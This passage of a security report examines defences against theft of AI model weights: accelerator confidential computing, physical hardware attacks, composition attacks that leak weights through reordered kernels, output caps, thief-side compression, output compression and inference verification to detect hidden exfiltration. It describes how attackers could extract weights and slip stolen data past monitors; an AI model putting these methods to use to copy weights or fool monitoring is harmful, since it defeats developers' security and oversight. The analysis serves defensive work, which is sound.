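|---|---|
| Its own built-in identity and key storage | A host that reads the keys or passes off another device as the accelerator |
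| Control over its own memory | A host that reads the weights after the accelerator decrypts them |
| Encrypted links to other accelerators | Someone who taps the connections between chips |
| Checks on the signature of all code, including firmware | An attacker who loads altered software |
| Tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted | Someone who attacks the chip or its memory physically |

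Thiergart and colleagues also require the accelerator to block the host's access to its memory before decrypting incoming data, and to finish encrypting its results before restoring that access. Doing either in the wrong order would give the host a brief chance to read the weights or other secrets.

Commercial chips did not yet meet these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs offered confidential computing, but they depended on a trusted execution environment in the host's processor to isolate memory and verify code. An attacker who defeated the processor's protection could therefore undermine the GPU's too. The draft relies on Nvidia documents from 2023 and 2025, so it may not describe newer chips accurately.

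Thiergart and colleagues also found that manufacturers still excluded physical attacks from their threat models, the statements of which attacks a product should resist. RAND had noted this gap in 2024.

### Physical attacks on trusted hardware

Two academic papers from 2025 showed that this exclusion matters in practice. *Battering RAM* got past the memory protections of Intel and AMD server processors with a device that cost about $50. A few weeks later, *TEE.fail* extracted secret attestation keys from newer processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. An attacker with such keys can make an unprotected machine pass for a protected one, and *TEE.fail* showed that this also undermined the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs.

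Intel and AMD responded that their products were not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. That is consistent with their published threat models, but it leaves customers to keep attackers away from the machine. Both attacks needed physical access, so they don't show that someone could steal weights this way over the internet.

This risk is greater when a model runs on somebody else's premises. In a developer's own guarded data centre, an attacker would have to get past the guards or recruit a technician. Gekker and colleagues see confidential computing as attractive partly because it could let a developer run its model on hardware it doesn't own and still keep control of the weights. But the owner of that hardware has the time, privacy and access that a physical attack requires. On the evidence from 2025, a developer shouldn't rely on current chips alone to protect valuable weights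 from a hostile owner.

Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection to cover the computing cores and memory as well as key storage, because the weights must be unencrypted during computation. A chip that detects tampering might erase its secrets. They also want chip makers to guard against tampering during design and manufacture, since someone who alters a chip at the factory could bypass every later protection.

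### When permitted operations leak the weights together

Signed code on a perfectly protected chip can still leak the weights if the attacker chooses the order in which the code runs. To run a model, the host usually sends the accelerator a long series of small programs, called kernels, each of which performs a step such as multiplying two matrices or copying a block of memory. The developer can check and sign every kernel, but a compromised host may be able to change their order.

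Suppose one kernel multiplies a matrix of weights, W, by a list of numbers, x, and another sends finished results out of the chip. Ordinary inference needs both. Normally, many other steps transform the product W · x before anything leaves the chip, so the user never sees the product itself. But a compromised host could set x to (1, 0, 0, …), which makes the product exactly the first column of W, and then run the output kernel immediately. By moving the 1 to each position in turn, the host would get every column, which would take only 8,192 multiplications for a matrix with 8,192 columns.

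Encrypting the output might not help, because the attacker might also be the customer entitled to decrypt it. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack because it combines individually harmless operations. A security team faces a similar problem when it certifies an interface, but here the operations are much more basic and the attacker can combine them in far more ways.

According to Thiergart and colleagues, chips at the time had no mechanism to prevent such attacks, but two remedies were promising. One is for the accelerator's firmware to check the whole sequence of operations against an approved list. In the example, the firmware would refuse to output anything after a single multiplication. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, works this way. It also doesn't require the host's processor to be trustworthy, which would avoid the dependence that Thiergart and colleagues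 criticised in Blackwell.

The other remedy is to join many small steps into one larger program, called a fused kernel, whose intermediate results the host can't reach. The developer then allows only fused kernels that it has verified not to leak the weights, either individually or in combination. The host can no longer run a separate multiplication kernel like the one in the example. The developer doesn't have to wait for a chip maker to change the firmware, but it has to write and verify more complicated programs.

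Both methods seem best suited to a public service, which repeats nearly the same calculation for every token. Research is harder because a new experiment often needs a new sequence of operations, and somebody would have to approve each one. Thiergart and colleagues left open whether either method would be feasible for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability work. They also didn't know whether suitable accelerators would be available in time. Because such hardware features take years to develop, they urged AI developers to approach chip makers while the designs could still change.

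## How strict must the output limit on a research machine be?

Rate-limited access, RAND's alternative B, lets researchers run new experiments without having the code for each one approved, so it protects the weights only as well as it limits what leaves the machine.

RAND's example is a server with one connection that only takes in code and data and another that only sends out results, at up to 400 KB an hour. The input connection has to be truly one-way because, on an ordinary network link, the receiving computer sends back confirmations during an upload, and a hostile program could hide data in them. A data diode, a device that physically passes data in only one direction, would prevent this.

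### RAND's numbers on a one-terabyte model

RAND's suggested limits are inconsistent with each other. Besides the 400 KB an hour, RAND suggests keeping total output per year below 1 percent of the size of the weights. It also suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of 1 GB a month to use as she wishes, with a hard limit on the number of accounts, such as 50.

For a model of 1 TB, the 1 percent total is 10 GB a year. A connection that sends 400 KB an hour can carry 3.5 GB a year, or 0.35 percent, which is well within the total. (RAND describes this speed as about 100 bits per second, but it is about 890 bits, or 111 bytes, so RAND probably meant bytes.)

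The quotas allow far more. A researcher who uses her full gigabyte every month takes out 12 GB a year, or 1.2 percent of the model, which alone exceeds the total. Fifty researchers can take out 600 GB, or 60 percent. Elsewhere RAND limits this kind of access to 100 people rather than 50 accounts, and 100 quotas would come to 1.2 TB a year, more than the whole model. But the 400 KB connection carries only about 290 MB a month, less than a third of what RAND would allow one person.

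RAND offered these figures as examples and may not have meant them for the same machine. It may also have expected most researchers to use only a little of their quotas. But a security limit has to work when somebody is trying to abuse it. Fifty employees are unlikely to conspire to steal a model, but an attacker could extract as much without their help by taking over their accounts or the software that counts their quotas.

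A developer can still use quotas to share the allowance fairly among researchers, as long as it sets a separate cap on the total. If the quotas add up to more than the cap, researchers will sometimes have to wait, but a thief with every password still can't exceed the cap.

### How small a useful copy can be

A thief may not need the whole terabyte. What matters is the effective size of the weights, the smallest amount of data that would give the thief a usefully capable copy. In bytes, it is roughly

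effective size = N × f × b / 8,

where N is the number of weights, f is the fraction of them that the thief needs, and b is the number of bits the thief keeps for each one.

Suppose the terabyte consists of 500 billion weights at 16 bits each. RAND notes that models still perform decently with 4 bits per weight, which would reduce the terabyte to 250 GB. The thief may also not need all the weights. Many models use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides much of the network into parts called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. RAND thinks a portion of such a model, perhaps 25 percent, might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. If both reductions worked together, the thief would need only 62.5 GB, one sixteenth of the stored size.

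RAND doesn't claim they would work together, but it expects people to find more savings. It therefore advises developers to assume the effective size is at least ten times smaller than the stored size, and preferably even smaller.

With a tenfold reduction, the thief needs to send 100 GB. One researcher using her full quota would take more than eight years to send it, but fifty would need only two months. That assumes they spread their output evenly. If the quotas reset on the first of the month and have no hourly limit, the fifty accounts could send 50 GB on the last day of one month and another 50 GB the next day. The 400 KB connection, which doesn't allow large bursts, would take more than 28 years.

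The discount also lowers any limit set as a percentage of the weights. RAND saw no clear evidence that a small part of the weights, such as 1 percent, would be useful to a thief, though it warned that this could change. One percent of the stored terabyte is 10 GB, but that is a tenth of the effective size of 100 GB. RAND advises using a discounted size when setting limits, which implies a total of 1 GB a year, or about 114 KB an hour. RAND's example of 400 KB an hour is therefore more than three times too high for a terabyte model, though it would suit a model of 3.5 TB.

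### What newer compression results do to the limit

A tenfold margin may not be enough. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) reported in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that thieves could make models 16 to 100 times smaller with "minimal trade-offs". Developers who compress their own models want them to run quickly afterwards, but a thief can accept a copy that needs further training before it works well, because this costs far less than training a model from scratch.

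The evidence is much stronger for the bottom of that range than for the top. The best result came from Qwen2-1.5B, a small public model with 1.5 billion weights. Brown and colleagues compressed it about fourteenfold, from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. After the repair training, it scored 54.9 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, down from 56.5 percent before compression. At 28-fold compression, the score fell to 48.4 percent. Guessing gets about 25 percent.

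A version with 7 billion weights lost more, falling from 70.5 to 48.5 percent at a little over tenfold compression, although it also had much less repair training. Even for the smaller model, a multiple-choice score doesn't measure how well the compressed copy would do on long, difficult tasks, and the ability to do those tasks is often what makes a frontier model worth stealing.

The top of the range depends on a model with 70 billion weights. Brown and colleagues found that its weights stayed numerically close to the originals even at 160-fold compression, but they didn't test what the compressed model could do. They also found signs that larger models are easier to compress. If this holds for frontier models, which are larger, the small-model results could understate how much frontier weights can be compressed.

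*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also cites a finding that about one bit per weight is probably feasible. That finding comes from earlier work by two of the same researchers, so the citation is not independent confirmation.

These multiples are relative to 16 bits per weight. If a developer already stores its model at 8 bits per weight, one-bit compression should make it eight times smaller, not 16. Calculating the effective size from the number of weights is therefore safer than dividing the file size by a standard multiple.

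The table shows how long a thief who used the whole allowance would take to send out the full terabyte, or a copy a tenth or a hundredth of that size. It includes RAND's SL4 example, which limits all continuous connections out of the protected system to a combined 5 percent a year.

| Output allowance for a 1 TB model | Data per year | Time for 1 TB | Time for 100 GB | Time for 10 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
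| 400 KB an hour in total | 3.5 GB | 285 years | 29 years | 2.9 years |
| 1 percent of stored size a year in total | 10 GB | 100 years | 10 years | 1 year |
| One quota of 1 GB a month | 12 GB | 83 years | 8.3 years | 10 months |
| 5 percent of stored size a year in total | 50 GB | 20 years | 2 years | about 10 weeks |
| 50 quotas | 600 GB | 20 months | 2 months | 6 days |
| 100 quotas | 1,200 GB | 10 months | 1 month | 3 days |

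The right-hand column is a pessimistic case that nobody has demonstrated on a frontier model, but a developer choosing a limit for a dangerous model should at least know how the limit would perform in that case. For ten years of protection, a tenfold discount allows 10 GB a year in total and a hundredfold discount allows 1 GB a year, and the quotas fail on either assumption.

Developers can't yet do much to make their weights harder to compress. When Brown and colleagues trained a small model to resist compression, the cost of compressing it rose by only 3 to 10 percent.

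### What a slow theft gives the defender

An output limit doesn't prevent theft outright. It gives the developer more time to notice the theft, and more time for the model to become outdated. Brown and colleagues use a simple formula for the chance of noticing. If the defender has a probability p of detecting the theft on any given day, the thief's chance of finishing undetected after T days is

(1 − p)^T.

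They assume that p, the chance on any given day that the theft is stopped, is 0.1 percent. Fifty accounts sending out 100 GB over 61 days then have a 94 percent chance of finishing, while one researcher, who would need 8.3 years to send the same amount, has a 5 percent chance. If p is 1 percent, the fifty accounts finish about 54 percent of the time and the lone researcher almost never does.

The daily probability is a guess, and in practice it would depend on what the thief does. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out the extra risk a thief takes by working faster. Fifty accounts that all use their full quotas every month would be much more conspicuous than one. Still, the formula shows why a limit and a monitoring team are worth more together, since a limit without monitoring only slows the theft.

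Monitoring can also slow the theft by forcing the thief to hide the stolen data among honest results. If only a share h of the output can carry hidden data, the time becomes

effective size / (yearly output × h).

Brown and colleagues assume that h, the share of output that can carry stolen data, is at most one tenth for ordinary-looking text from a public model. At that share, stealing 100 GB through a limit of 10 GB a year would take 100 years instead of ten. The share may be higher on a research machine, because a table of measurements and a table of stolen weights can look much the same to a reviewer. The team could make hiding data harder without lowering the limit by asking for results in readable text where possible. Researchers could then send large numerical tables only as an exception, after somebody has looked at the code that produced them.

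A thief who needs many years to copy the weights also risks ending up with pieces that don't match, if the developer keeps training the model during that time. Brown and colleagues tested a way to cause such mismatches deliberately, by regularly changing the weights without changing the model's behaviour. They found that an attacker could undo the change for a single layer, though rebuilding the whole model seemed much harder. The method might add some protection, but a developer shouldn't rely on it.

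### When an output limit fails

Small models are the clearest problem. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights takes up 3.5 GB. One researcher could copy it out in four months without exceeding her quota, and even the 400 KB connection could carry it in a year. To keep the total below 1 percent of 3.5 GB a year, the developer would have to limit the whole team to about 4 KB an hour, a little more than a page of text. RAND acknowledges that its approach may no longer be workable if much smaller models gain capabilities that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. A developer that trains small models to reproduce its large model's skills should calculate a separate limit for each one.

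The secret part of a large model can also be small if the thief already has the rest. Developers often adapt a model with LoRA, which stores the changes to each large matrix as the product of two thin ones. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, use it to specialise models for different kinds of text. For a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 weights and thin matrices 16 numbers wide, the change takes up 0.4 percent as much space as the matrix. If the developer built its model this way on published weights, or on an older version that has already leaked, the thief needs only the changes, which might come to about 4 GB for a terabyte model.

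Encryption keys are even smaller. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes, which the 400 KB connection can send in less than a third of a second. If the thief can get an encrypted copy of the weights elsewhere, such as from a poorly guarded backup, they only need to get the key out of the research machine. The researcher's code must therefore be able to use the weights without being able to read the key.

The limit must also cover every connection that carries data off the server. Besides results, a server may send out error logs, backups, performance data for the maintenance team and messages to an administrator's screen. RAND requires a cap at SL3 only where a developer relies on alternative B. At SL4, it caps the combined data rate of all continuous connections from the protected system and wants hardware to enforce the cap, for example through cables that can't carry data faster than the cap allows.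 A hardware cap still holds if an attacker takes over the server and changes its software settings.

Extra copies cause a similar problem, even if each is well guarded. If five research servers hold the same weights and each may send out 1 percent of them a year, a thief with access to all five can collect a different part from each and get 5 percent a year. The developer has to set one total limit for the model and divide it among the machines.

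Developers sometimes have to move the whole model, for instance to a new data centre. At 10 GB a year, this would take a century, so the transfer has to bypass the limit. Thiergart and colleagues propose sending the model on encrypted physical media. This is reasonable, but a thief may find it easier to steal the encrypted drive and its key than to spend years copying the model over the slow connection.

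### What would settle the experts' dispute

RAND's experts disagreed about whether output limits work and whether researchers can tolerate them, but RAND didn't say who held which view or what limits the experts had in mind.

The two groups may have been imagining different limits or different work. A loose limit costs researchers little but does little to stop a thief, and a very strict one does the reverse. An output limit is worth having only if some value lies between what honest researchers need and what a thief could use:

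needed output per year < limit < effective size / years of protection wanted.

For a terabyte model with a tenfold discount and ten years of protection, the limit must be below 10 GB a year. Divided among 50 researchers, that is up to 200 MB a year each, or about 550 KB a day. That is around 180 pages of plain text a day, more than anyone will read. A record of the loss at each of a million training steps would take about 4 MB, or roughly a week's allowance. With a hundredfold discount, each researcher would get about 18 pages a day, which would still be workable for someone who mostly reads summaries.

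People who work with pictures or raw data would use up their quotas quickly. High-definition video uses about 5 megabits a second, so a researcher who watched the machine's screen over such a link would use up her 200 MB in just over five minutes. A common programming mistake could also use up the quota by printing millions of error messages. RAND acknowledges that developers may need new software to communicate with less data and to stop users from exhausting their quotas by accident. Some interpretability researchers may need to take out far more data than any safe limit would allow.

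Better tools can reduce how much output researchers need. Thiergart and colleagues suggest summarising results on the protected side and sending out only the necessary information. Researchers can also compress their text. According to Rinberg and colleagues, common compression software shrinks most text to about a third of its size, and methods based on language models can shrink familiar kinds of text to about a tenth. But compressed text looks like random data, as stolen weights might, so the monitoring software should read the results first and then compress them itself.

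Since RAND's interviews, several people working on the problem have supported limits. Greenblatt argued for them in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, because weights are far larger than most secrets. Brown and colleagues call strict upload limits one of the most straightforward and effective defences, even though their results show that thieves may need to send much less data than expected. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" that restrict how fast data can leave the environments holding its weights, so at least one frontier developer found some version practical.

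Much of this support concerns servers that answer customers, where the calculation is different. In the comments under *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* on the forum LessWrong, a defender of the proposal said it made sense only if a developer's total output was comparable in size to the weights of its best model. Fifty researchers should meet that condition much more easily than a service with millions of customers. Thiergart and colleagues make a similar assumption in their draft standard and call for other controls if the necessary outputs aren't much smaller than the model, but they don't give a number for the limit. They also allow only approved code to run next to the weights, so they keep RAND's output limit but not the freedom to run any program, which was the attraction of alternative B.

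Developers could gather much of the evidence needed to settle the dispute. Before enforcing any limit, they could measure what their researchers send out over a few months and see how much of it a summary could replace. They could compress their own frontier models as a thief would and test what the copies can still do, rather than guessing from small models. They could also have a friendly team try to get data out slowly, to learn whether the cap covers every connection and how soon anyone notices. At SL4, RAND already asks for attempts to get the weights out, both by hand and with software that keeps trying automatically.

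The developer would have to recalculate the output limit whenever compression improves. If someone finds a way to make a useful copy of the weights half as large, the same limit would protect them for half as long.

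## Can a public service run under an output limit?

A developer can ask 50 researchers to use less output, but a public service exists to send output to customers. RAND's hardware-enforced cap for SL4 still covers the whole protected system, including any public-facing servers in it. RAND's example cap is 5 percent of the model's size per year, which for a 1 TB model is 50 GB a year, or 137 MB a day. At 2 KB per answer, roughly 300 words, the service could give fewer than 70,000 answers a day to all its customers combined.

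Separate limits for each customer wouldn't be enough, since a thief can use many accounts. A public service can run under a strict cap only if its customers need little output compared with the size of the weights, or if the developer can shrink that output before it leaves. Ryan Greenblatt argued in a 2024 post for Redwood Research that both might be true of a company's most powerful model.

### Why a top model's output might be small

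Greenblatt reasoned that if customers wanted vastly more text from a model than it was trained on, the developer would do better to put a larger share of its money into training and sell a better model. He therefore expected a company's best model to process at most ten to a hundred times as many tokens in service as in training, and possibly far fewer.

Greenblatt combined this with the Chinchilla scaling law, a rule for getting the best model out of a fixed amount of computing. Following it means training on about 20 tokens for every weight. If the model processes as many tokens over its lifetime in service as it did in training, that is also about 20 per weight, a total he considered roughly comparable to the number of weights.

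At 17 bits a token, 20 tokens per weight come to 340 bits. A weight usually takes up 16 bits or fewer, so the output would be at least 21 times the size of the model, and more than 2,000 times at the top of Greenblatt's range. He called this ratio the main uncertainty in his proposal, and claimed only that total output probably wouldn't exceed the model's size by more than a few factors of ten. The rest of his argument is about how to remove those factors.

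Much of what a model processes doesn't have to leave the data centre. Customers already have their own prompts, and a prompt may include a long document or thousands of lines of code. They also usually don't need the reasoning a model writes before its answer. If the model drafts several answers and picks the best, only that one has to go out. Greenblatt would store the rest inside for later inspection. Staff who use the model heavily could work on machines next to the data centre, behind a separate limit.

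Under a strict limit, developers would probably also have to stop sending encrypted blocks of hidden reasoning to customers' software, because encrypted data looks random and barely compresses.

Greenblatt estimated the output of a hypothetical GPT-6, well before OpenAI released a model of that name. He took GPT-4 to be 1 TB and assumed that each generation would have ten times as many weights, which made GPT-6 100 TB. He then supposed that it wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people. At 17 bits a token, the output would total 1,700 TB, or 17 times the size of the model. At 0.1 bits a token, which he hoped compression might achieve, it would total 10 TB, a tenth of the model's size.

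The result depends heavily on the model being very large. If developers learned to get the same abilities from a 1 TB model, the same amount of text would be ten times the model's size even at 0.1 bits a token. Greenblatt said he had ignored such efficiency gains. He also expected the plan to work less well for a company's cheaper models, which are smaller and write far more text.

Greenblatt put the chance at about 25 percent that the plan could fairly cheaply force a thief to get past the data centre's physical security, for instance to carry the weights out on a drive. He thought it about 60 percent likely that compressing outputs and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defence even without such a guarantee. These are one person's guesses, and he said that he was not a security expert and that no expert had reviewed the post.

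### Compressing answers against a weaker model

Greenblatt's scheme uses two data centres. The inner one holds the strong model and has a strict output limit. The outer one deals with customers over the internet. Both hold a copy of the same weaker model. A request goes through five steps:

1. The outer data centre receives the customer's prompt, gives it a number, and sends both to the inner one.
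2. The strong model writes an answer.
3. The inner data centre runs the weaker model over the answer to see how well it would have predicted each token, and encodes the answer so that well-predicted tokens take up very little space.
4. It sends out the encoded answer with the request's number.
5. The outer data centre uses its own copy of the weaker model to turn the code back into text, which it sends to the customer.

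The method in the third step is called arithmetic coding. If the weaker model gave a token the probability q, the token costs about

−log₂ q bits.

A token takes 0.1 bits to send if the weaker model gave it a 93 percent probability, 1 bit if the probability was 50 percent, and about 10 bits if it was one in a thousand. In effect, the strong model sends only the parts of its answer that the weaker model didn't predict. The average can be as low as 0.1 bits per token only if the weaker model predicts nearly everything the strong one writes.

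The outer data centre has an ordinary internet connection, so the weaker model is easier to steal. The developer has to choose one whose theft it could accept, such as a published model or an old one of its own. To protect GPT-5, Greenblatt suggested using GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. A more capable model would compress the answers better, but its theft would also matter more.

Developers could improve the compression by training the weaker model to imitate the strong one, and the strong one to write short answers that the weaker one can easily predict. They would also have to cut the overhead of each message. Greenblatt imagined sending ten tokens for each of 128 customers at once, which would take about 128 bits at 0.1 bits a token. The addressing information that normally accompanies an internet message would be larger than that, so he assumed the developer would write its own network protocol.

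Decoding is also difficult in practice because both data centres must calculate exactly the same probabilities. Different machines round numbers slightly differently, and one small disagreement can garble the rest of an answer. Rinberg and colleagues suggested restarting the code at regular intervals so that an error spoils only one block, but they still considered the problem unsolved.

### What compression has achieved so far

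In a small test included in Greenblatt's post, Fabien Roger trained one model to imitate a bigger model's answers. The answers could then be compressed to less than 1 bit per token, but Greenblatt thought reaching 0.1 bits was unlikely without further measures. The models were weak and always chose their most likely token, which makes text easier to predict.

The larger tests by Rinberg and colleagues in 2026 used Anthropic's Claude models and a collection of real chatbot conversations. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a 2026 post by the same team (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues), converts the results into days of protection. It assumes a 1 TB model and a service that sends out 1 TB of text a day. Without compression, a thief who took over all the traffic would need one day to copy out the model.

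| Method | Compressed size as a share of the original | Rough bits per token | Time to send out 1 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic coding with a general weaker model | 0.18 | 3 | 5 days |
| The same, with the weaker model adapted to the topic | 0.09 | 1.5 | 10 days |
| Shortening the answer before coding it | 0.034 to 0.039 | 0.6 | 20 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 0.0006 to 0.0037 | 0.01 to 0.06 | 250 days |

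The upper two rows use the real conversations, and the customer gets the strong model's exact output. In the second row, the developer trains a small LoRA adapter for each topic. Software that chose the topic from the prompt alone did almost as well, with a ratio of 0.10. This is the best evidence for what a developer could use now, and it falls short of Greenblatt's 0.1 bits by a factor of about 15.

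For the third row, the strong model rewrote its answers to contest mathematics problems as briefly as possible, which cut them to about a quarter of their length. Choosing the most compressible versions barely affected accuracy, but Rinberg and colleagues didn't test whether the answers were still clear or complete enough to learn from. Customers who want an explanation may find the compressed answers inadequate.

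The fourth row works like the game Twenty Questions. A small model outside the inner data centre drafts an answer, asks the strong model ten yes-or-no questions about it, and revises the draft using the replies. The inner data centre can run the same small model to work out the questions itself, so only ten bits have to leave.

This beats 0.1 bits a token, but the method often fails. On problems that a stronger model could solve and the small one couldn't, it solved 23 to 72 percent in the easier sets and 7 to 38 percent in the harder ones. These figures overstate its performance, because the strong model could see the correct answer when it replied. On the easier sets, the small model did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so much of the gain there came from checking its work. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* acknowledges that the 250 days would apply only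 if the method worked every time.

The assumed 1 TB of text a day also looks low. The post starts from about a trillion tokens a day on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and counts 2 bytes per token. That makes 2 TB, but the post gives 500 GB. If half the tokens are output and OpenAI produces four times as much as OpenRouter, as the post assumes, OpenAI's output would be about 4 TB a day, and all the times in the table would be a quarter as long.

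### A test on a large provider's traffic

Google (2025) reported in October that it was processing over 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month across all its products. AllMind's undated news summary, *Google's latest AI numbers are huge*, gives a later figure of 3.2 quadrillion. Neither figure separates input tokens from output tokens. The 2026 post on text compression contains a guess that half or fewer are output, and a commenter under it thought 10 percent plausible. The table uses 10 percent, which favours the defender. If the true share is half, the service sends out five times as much and the theft takes a fifth of the time.

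| Bits per output token | Output at 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month | Output at 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month |
|---|---|---|
| 17 (no compression) | 276 TB a month, or 1 TB every 2.6 hours | 680 TB a month, or 1 TB an hour |
| 1.5 (compression without loss) | 24 TB a month, or 1 TB in 30 hours | 60 TB a month, or 1 TB in 12 hours |
| 0.1 (Greenblatt's hope) | 1.6 TB a month, or 1 TB in 18 days | 4 TB a month, or 1 TB in a week |

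Under RAND's example limit of 5 percent a year, a 1 TB model could output 4 trillion tokens a year at 0.1 bits each. Google's models would produce roughly 400 to 1,000 times as many. A 10 TB model would allow ten times as much output, which is still far too little. A thief who can shrink the weights before sending them, as Brown and colleagues did with small models, needs less time than the table shows.

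Google's count covers many models, including small ones for simple tasks, so it overstates the output of any single model. Suppose that 1 percent of the output came from one top model of 1 TB, with 500 billion weights. That model would produce 31 to 77 tokens per weight each year, which is within the range Greenblatt expected. At 0.1 bits a token, a year of compressed output would be a fifth to a half of the model's size. His argument could hold for an expensive model that people use sparingly, if compression became about 15 times better. Even then, the output would be several times RAND's 5 percent.

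By this test, a strict cap on total output is impractical for a mass-market model but could work for one restricted to approved users. Without compression, a cap of 50 GB a year allows about 64 million tokens a day, enough to give a thousand users 50,000 tokens each (about 37,000 words). Compressing the output to 1.5 bits per token would allow more than 14,000 such users.

Agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks such as writing and testing software, need far more output. Based on answers from about 20 colleagues, *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates that a team of that size receives 5 GB a week from its models, mainly because of such work. That is 260 GB a year, five times the allowance. If this output compressed to a tenth of its size, as technical conversations did in the tests, these 20 people would still use half the allowance. A developer might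 have to run the agents inside the data centre and let only the finished work out. The team sent the models about 20 times as much data as it received, so Greenblatt seems right that most of the traffic goes inwards.

### Slowing the theft until people can respond

A looser limit may still be useful if it gives the developer time to act. In the comments under the compression post, its writer distinguished three speeds of theft. A fast theft finishes before anyone can intervene, as when 10,000 servers each send out a different ten-thousandth of the weights. An intermediate theft takes days or weeks, long enough for security staff to have a chance to notice and stop it. A slow theft takes so long, perhaps two years, that newer models have overtaken the stolen one by the end. He wanted output limits to turn fast thefts into intermediate ones, and monitoring to turn intermediate ones into slow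 ones.

A commenter objected that a thief who used all of OpenAI's output for a day would make every customer's request fail, which somebody would surely notice. On this view, the danger depends on how much spare capacity the limit leaves and how long the thief can get away with an obvious attack, which seems right. If a service normally sends 1 TB a day and its limit is 1.5 TB, to allow for busy periods, a thief could take 1 TB in two days without blocking any customer's answers.

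The writer agreed that the limit would need such a margin. He suggested a rule that allows short bursts but keeps a fixed daily total. If a thief could use only a tenth of the traffic, he said, the theft would take ten times as long. For the large provider in the previous table, it would take 10 to 26 hours without compression and five to twelve days at 1.5 bits a token. A security team working around the clock might well stop a week-long theft, but ten hours would leave very little time to find out what was happening and decide whether to shut down a major product.

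An output limit is attractive mainly because it is simple to check, since a short program or a slow enough cable can enforce it. Greenblatt proposed splitting the signal on the outgoing cable and counting the data with several independent devices, some made by different manufacturing processes in case one contained a backdoor. The developer would also have to account for less obvious signals, such as the timing of messages, which can carry a little information.

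### Checking that the outputs are genuine

Another way to slow a theft is to check that the text leaving the servers is what the model would have written. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this, designed for the case where a thief controls the servers and hides stolen data in ordinary-looking answers by altering the word choice.

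A model chooses its words partly at random, using random numbers that the software derives from a starting value called a seed. With the same weights, prompt and seed, the calculation should pick the same tokens again. The system records every prompt, answer and seed. A separate verification server reruns a random sample of the prompts on a trusted copy of the model, and the security team investigates large differences from the recorded answers. Checking an answer takes less processor time than generating it, because a processor can check all the tokens at once.

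But honest servers also sometimes produce different tokens from the same input. GPUs round numbers and may add them up in a different order each time, which can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. In the tests by Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, this could happen for about 2 percent of tokens. Their verifier estimates how likely it is that an honest server's rounding produced each token. It classes a token as dangerous if that is very unlikely and the model also ranked the token low.

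This puts a ceiling on what any hiding method can achieve. If the verifier would accept k different tokens at some point in an answer, a thief can hide at most

log₂ k bits

there. Where only one token is acceptable, the thief can hide nothing.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues tested the system on several public models with up to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real conversations. With the largest model, a thief could use less than 0.5 percent of the output's capacity, which makes theft more than 200 times slower. At 1 TB of traffic a day, stealing a 1 TB model would take over 200 days instead of one. They gave the false alarm rate as below 1 percent in one place and as 0.01 percent in another, a difference that matters to a service that sends out trillions of tokens.

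The ceiling holds only under strong assumptions. The thief must not be able to alter the logs, predict which answers the developer will check, or send data by any other route. The verification server, which holds another copy of the weights, must also be trustworthy. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues suggested isolating it almost completely, which is feasible because it doesn't have to answer customers quickly. A cap on total output requires far less trust, but even with the best compression so far it leaves a thief up to 1.5 bits a token, whereas verification would leave less than 0.1.

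Later papers report weaker results. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) estimates that the system slows a more capable attacker by about 100 times. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), a follow-up to which Keri Warr of Anthropic also contributed, examines when the system should raise an alarm. Raising it at the first dangerous token caused a false alarm in at least 98 percent of simulated runs of 250 honest answers and completely missed the simpler of two attacks. These alarm results apply to one way of using the original design, which left the developer to decide how to combine evidence from many tokens.

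Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues proposed a test that combines evidence from whole answers. It begins with a score of 1 and multiplies the score after each answer by

1 + λ(A − q),

where A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ sets how strongly the score reacts. If q is 10 percent and λ is 1, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 1.9 and a clean one multiplies it by 0.9. Honest answers should not increase the score on average, so it has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200, when the alarm goes off. (The full test averages seven such scores, which count mismatches of different severity.) After allowing for errors in q, they put the chance of any false alarm at 1 percent at most, however long the test runs.

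The test raised no false alarms in the experiments. It caught the simpler attack in every run, typically after 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knew the seeds was much harder to catch. On one model, the test always detected a leak of 0.026 bits a token, typically after 85 answers, but on another it never detected a leak of 0.03 bits within 250 answers. The guarantee also assumes that customers' prompts and the developer's software have not changed since the developer estimated q, so a busy company would have to repeat the estimate often.

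A leak of 0.03 bits a token is nearly negligible for a service that sends out 1 TB of text a day, since stealing a 1 TB model would take about a year and a half. At the volumes estimated for Google, it would take only one to two months if the thief controlled all the traffic and the test never detected the theft. Verification slows theft by some factor, so the busiest services remain the most exposed. Like an output limit, it can't protect small secrets such as encryption keys.

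### An intruder who uses the model in place

An output limit does not stop an intruder from running the model on the developer's own machines. Greenblatt thought this would probably do much less harm than theft of the weights, but could still cause huge problems. The developer can end it by shutting the intruder out or switching off the machines. Until then, the intruder can use a great deal of computing power at the developer's expense, possibly without the monitoring and refusals that customers face.

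The intruder may also want very little output from the model. Fifty pages of instructions for a weapon take up about 150 KB, a thousandth of the daily output allowed from a 1 TB system in RAND's example. An intruder who uses the model to attack other computers might need to send out even less at a time.

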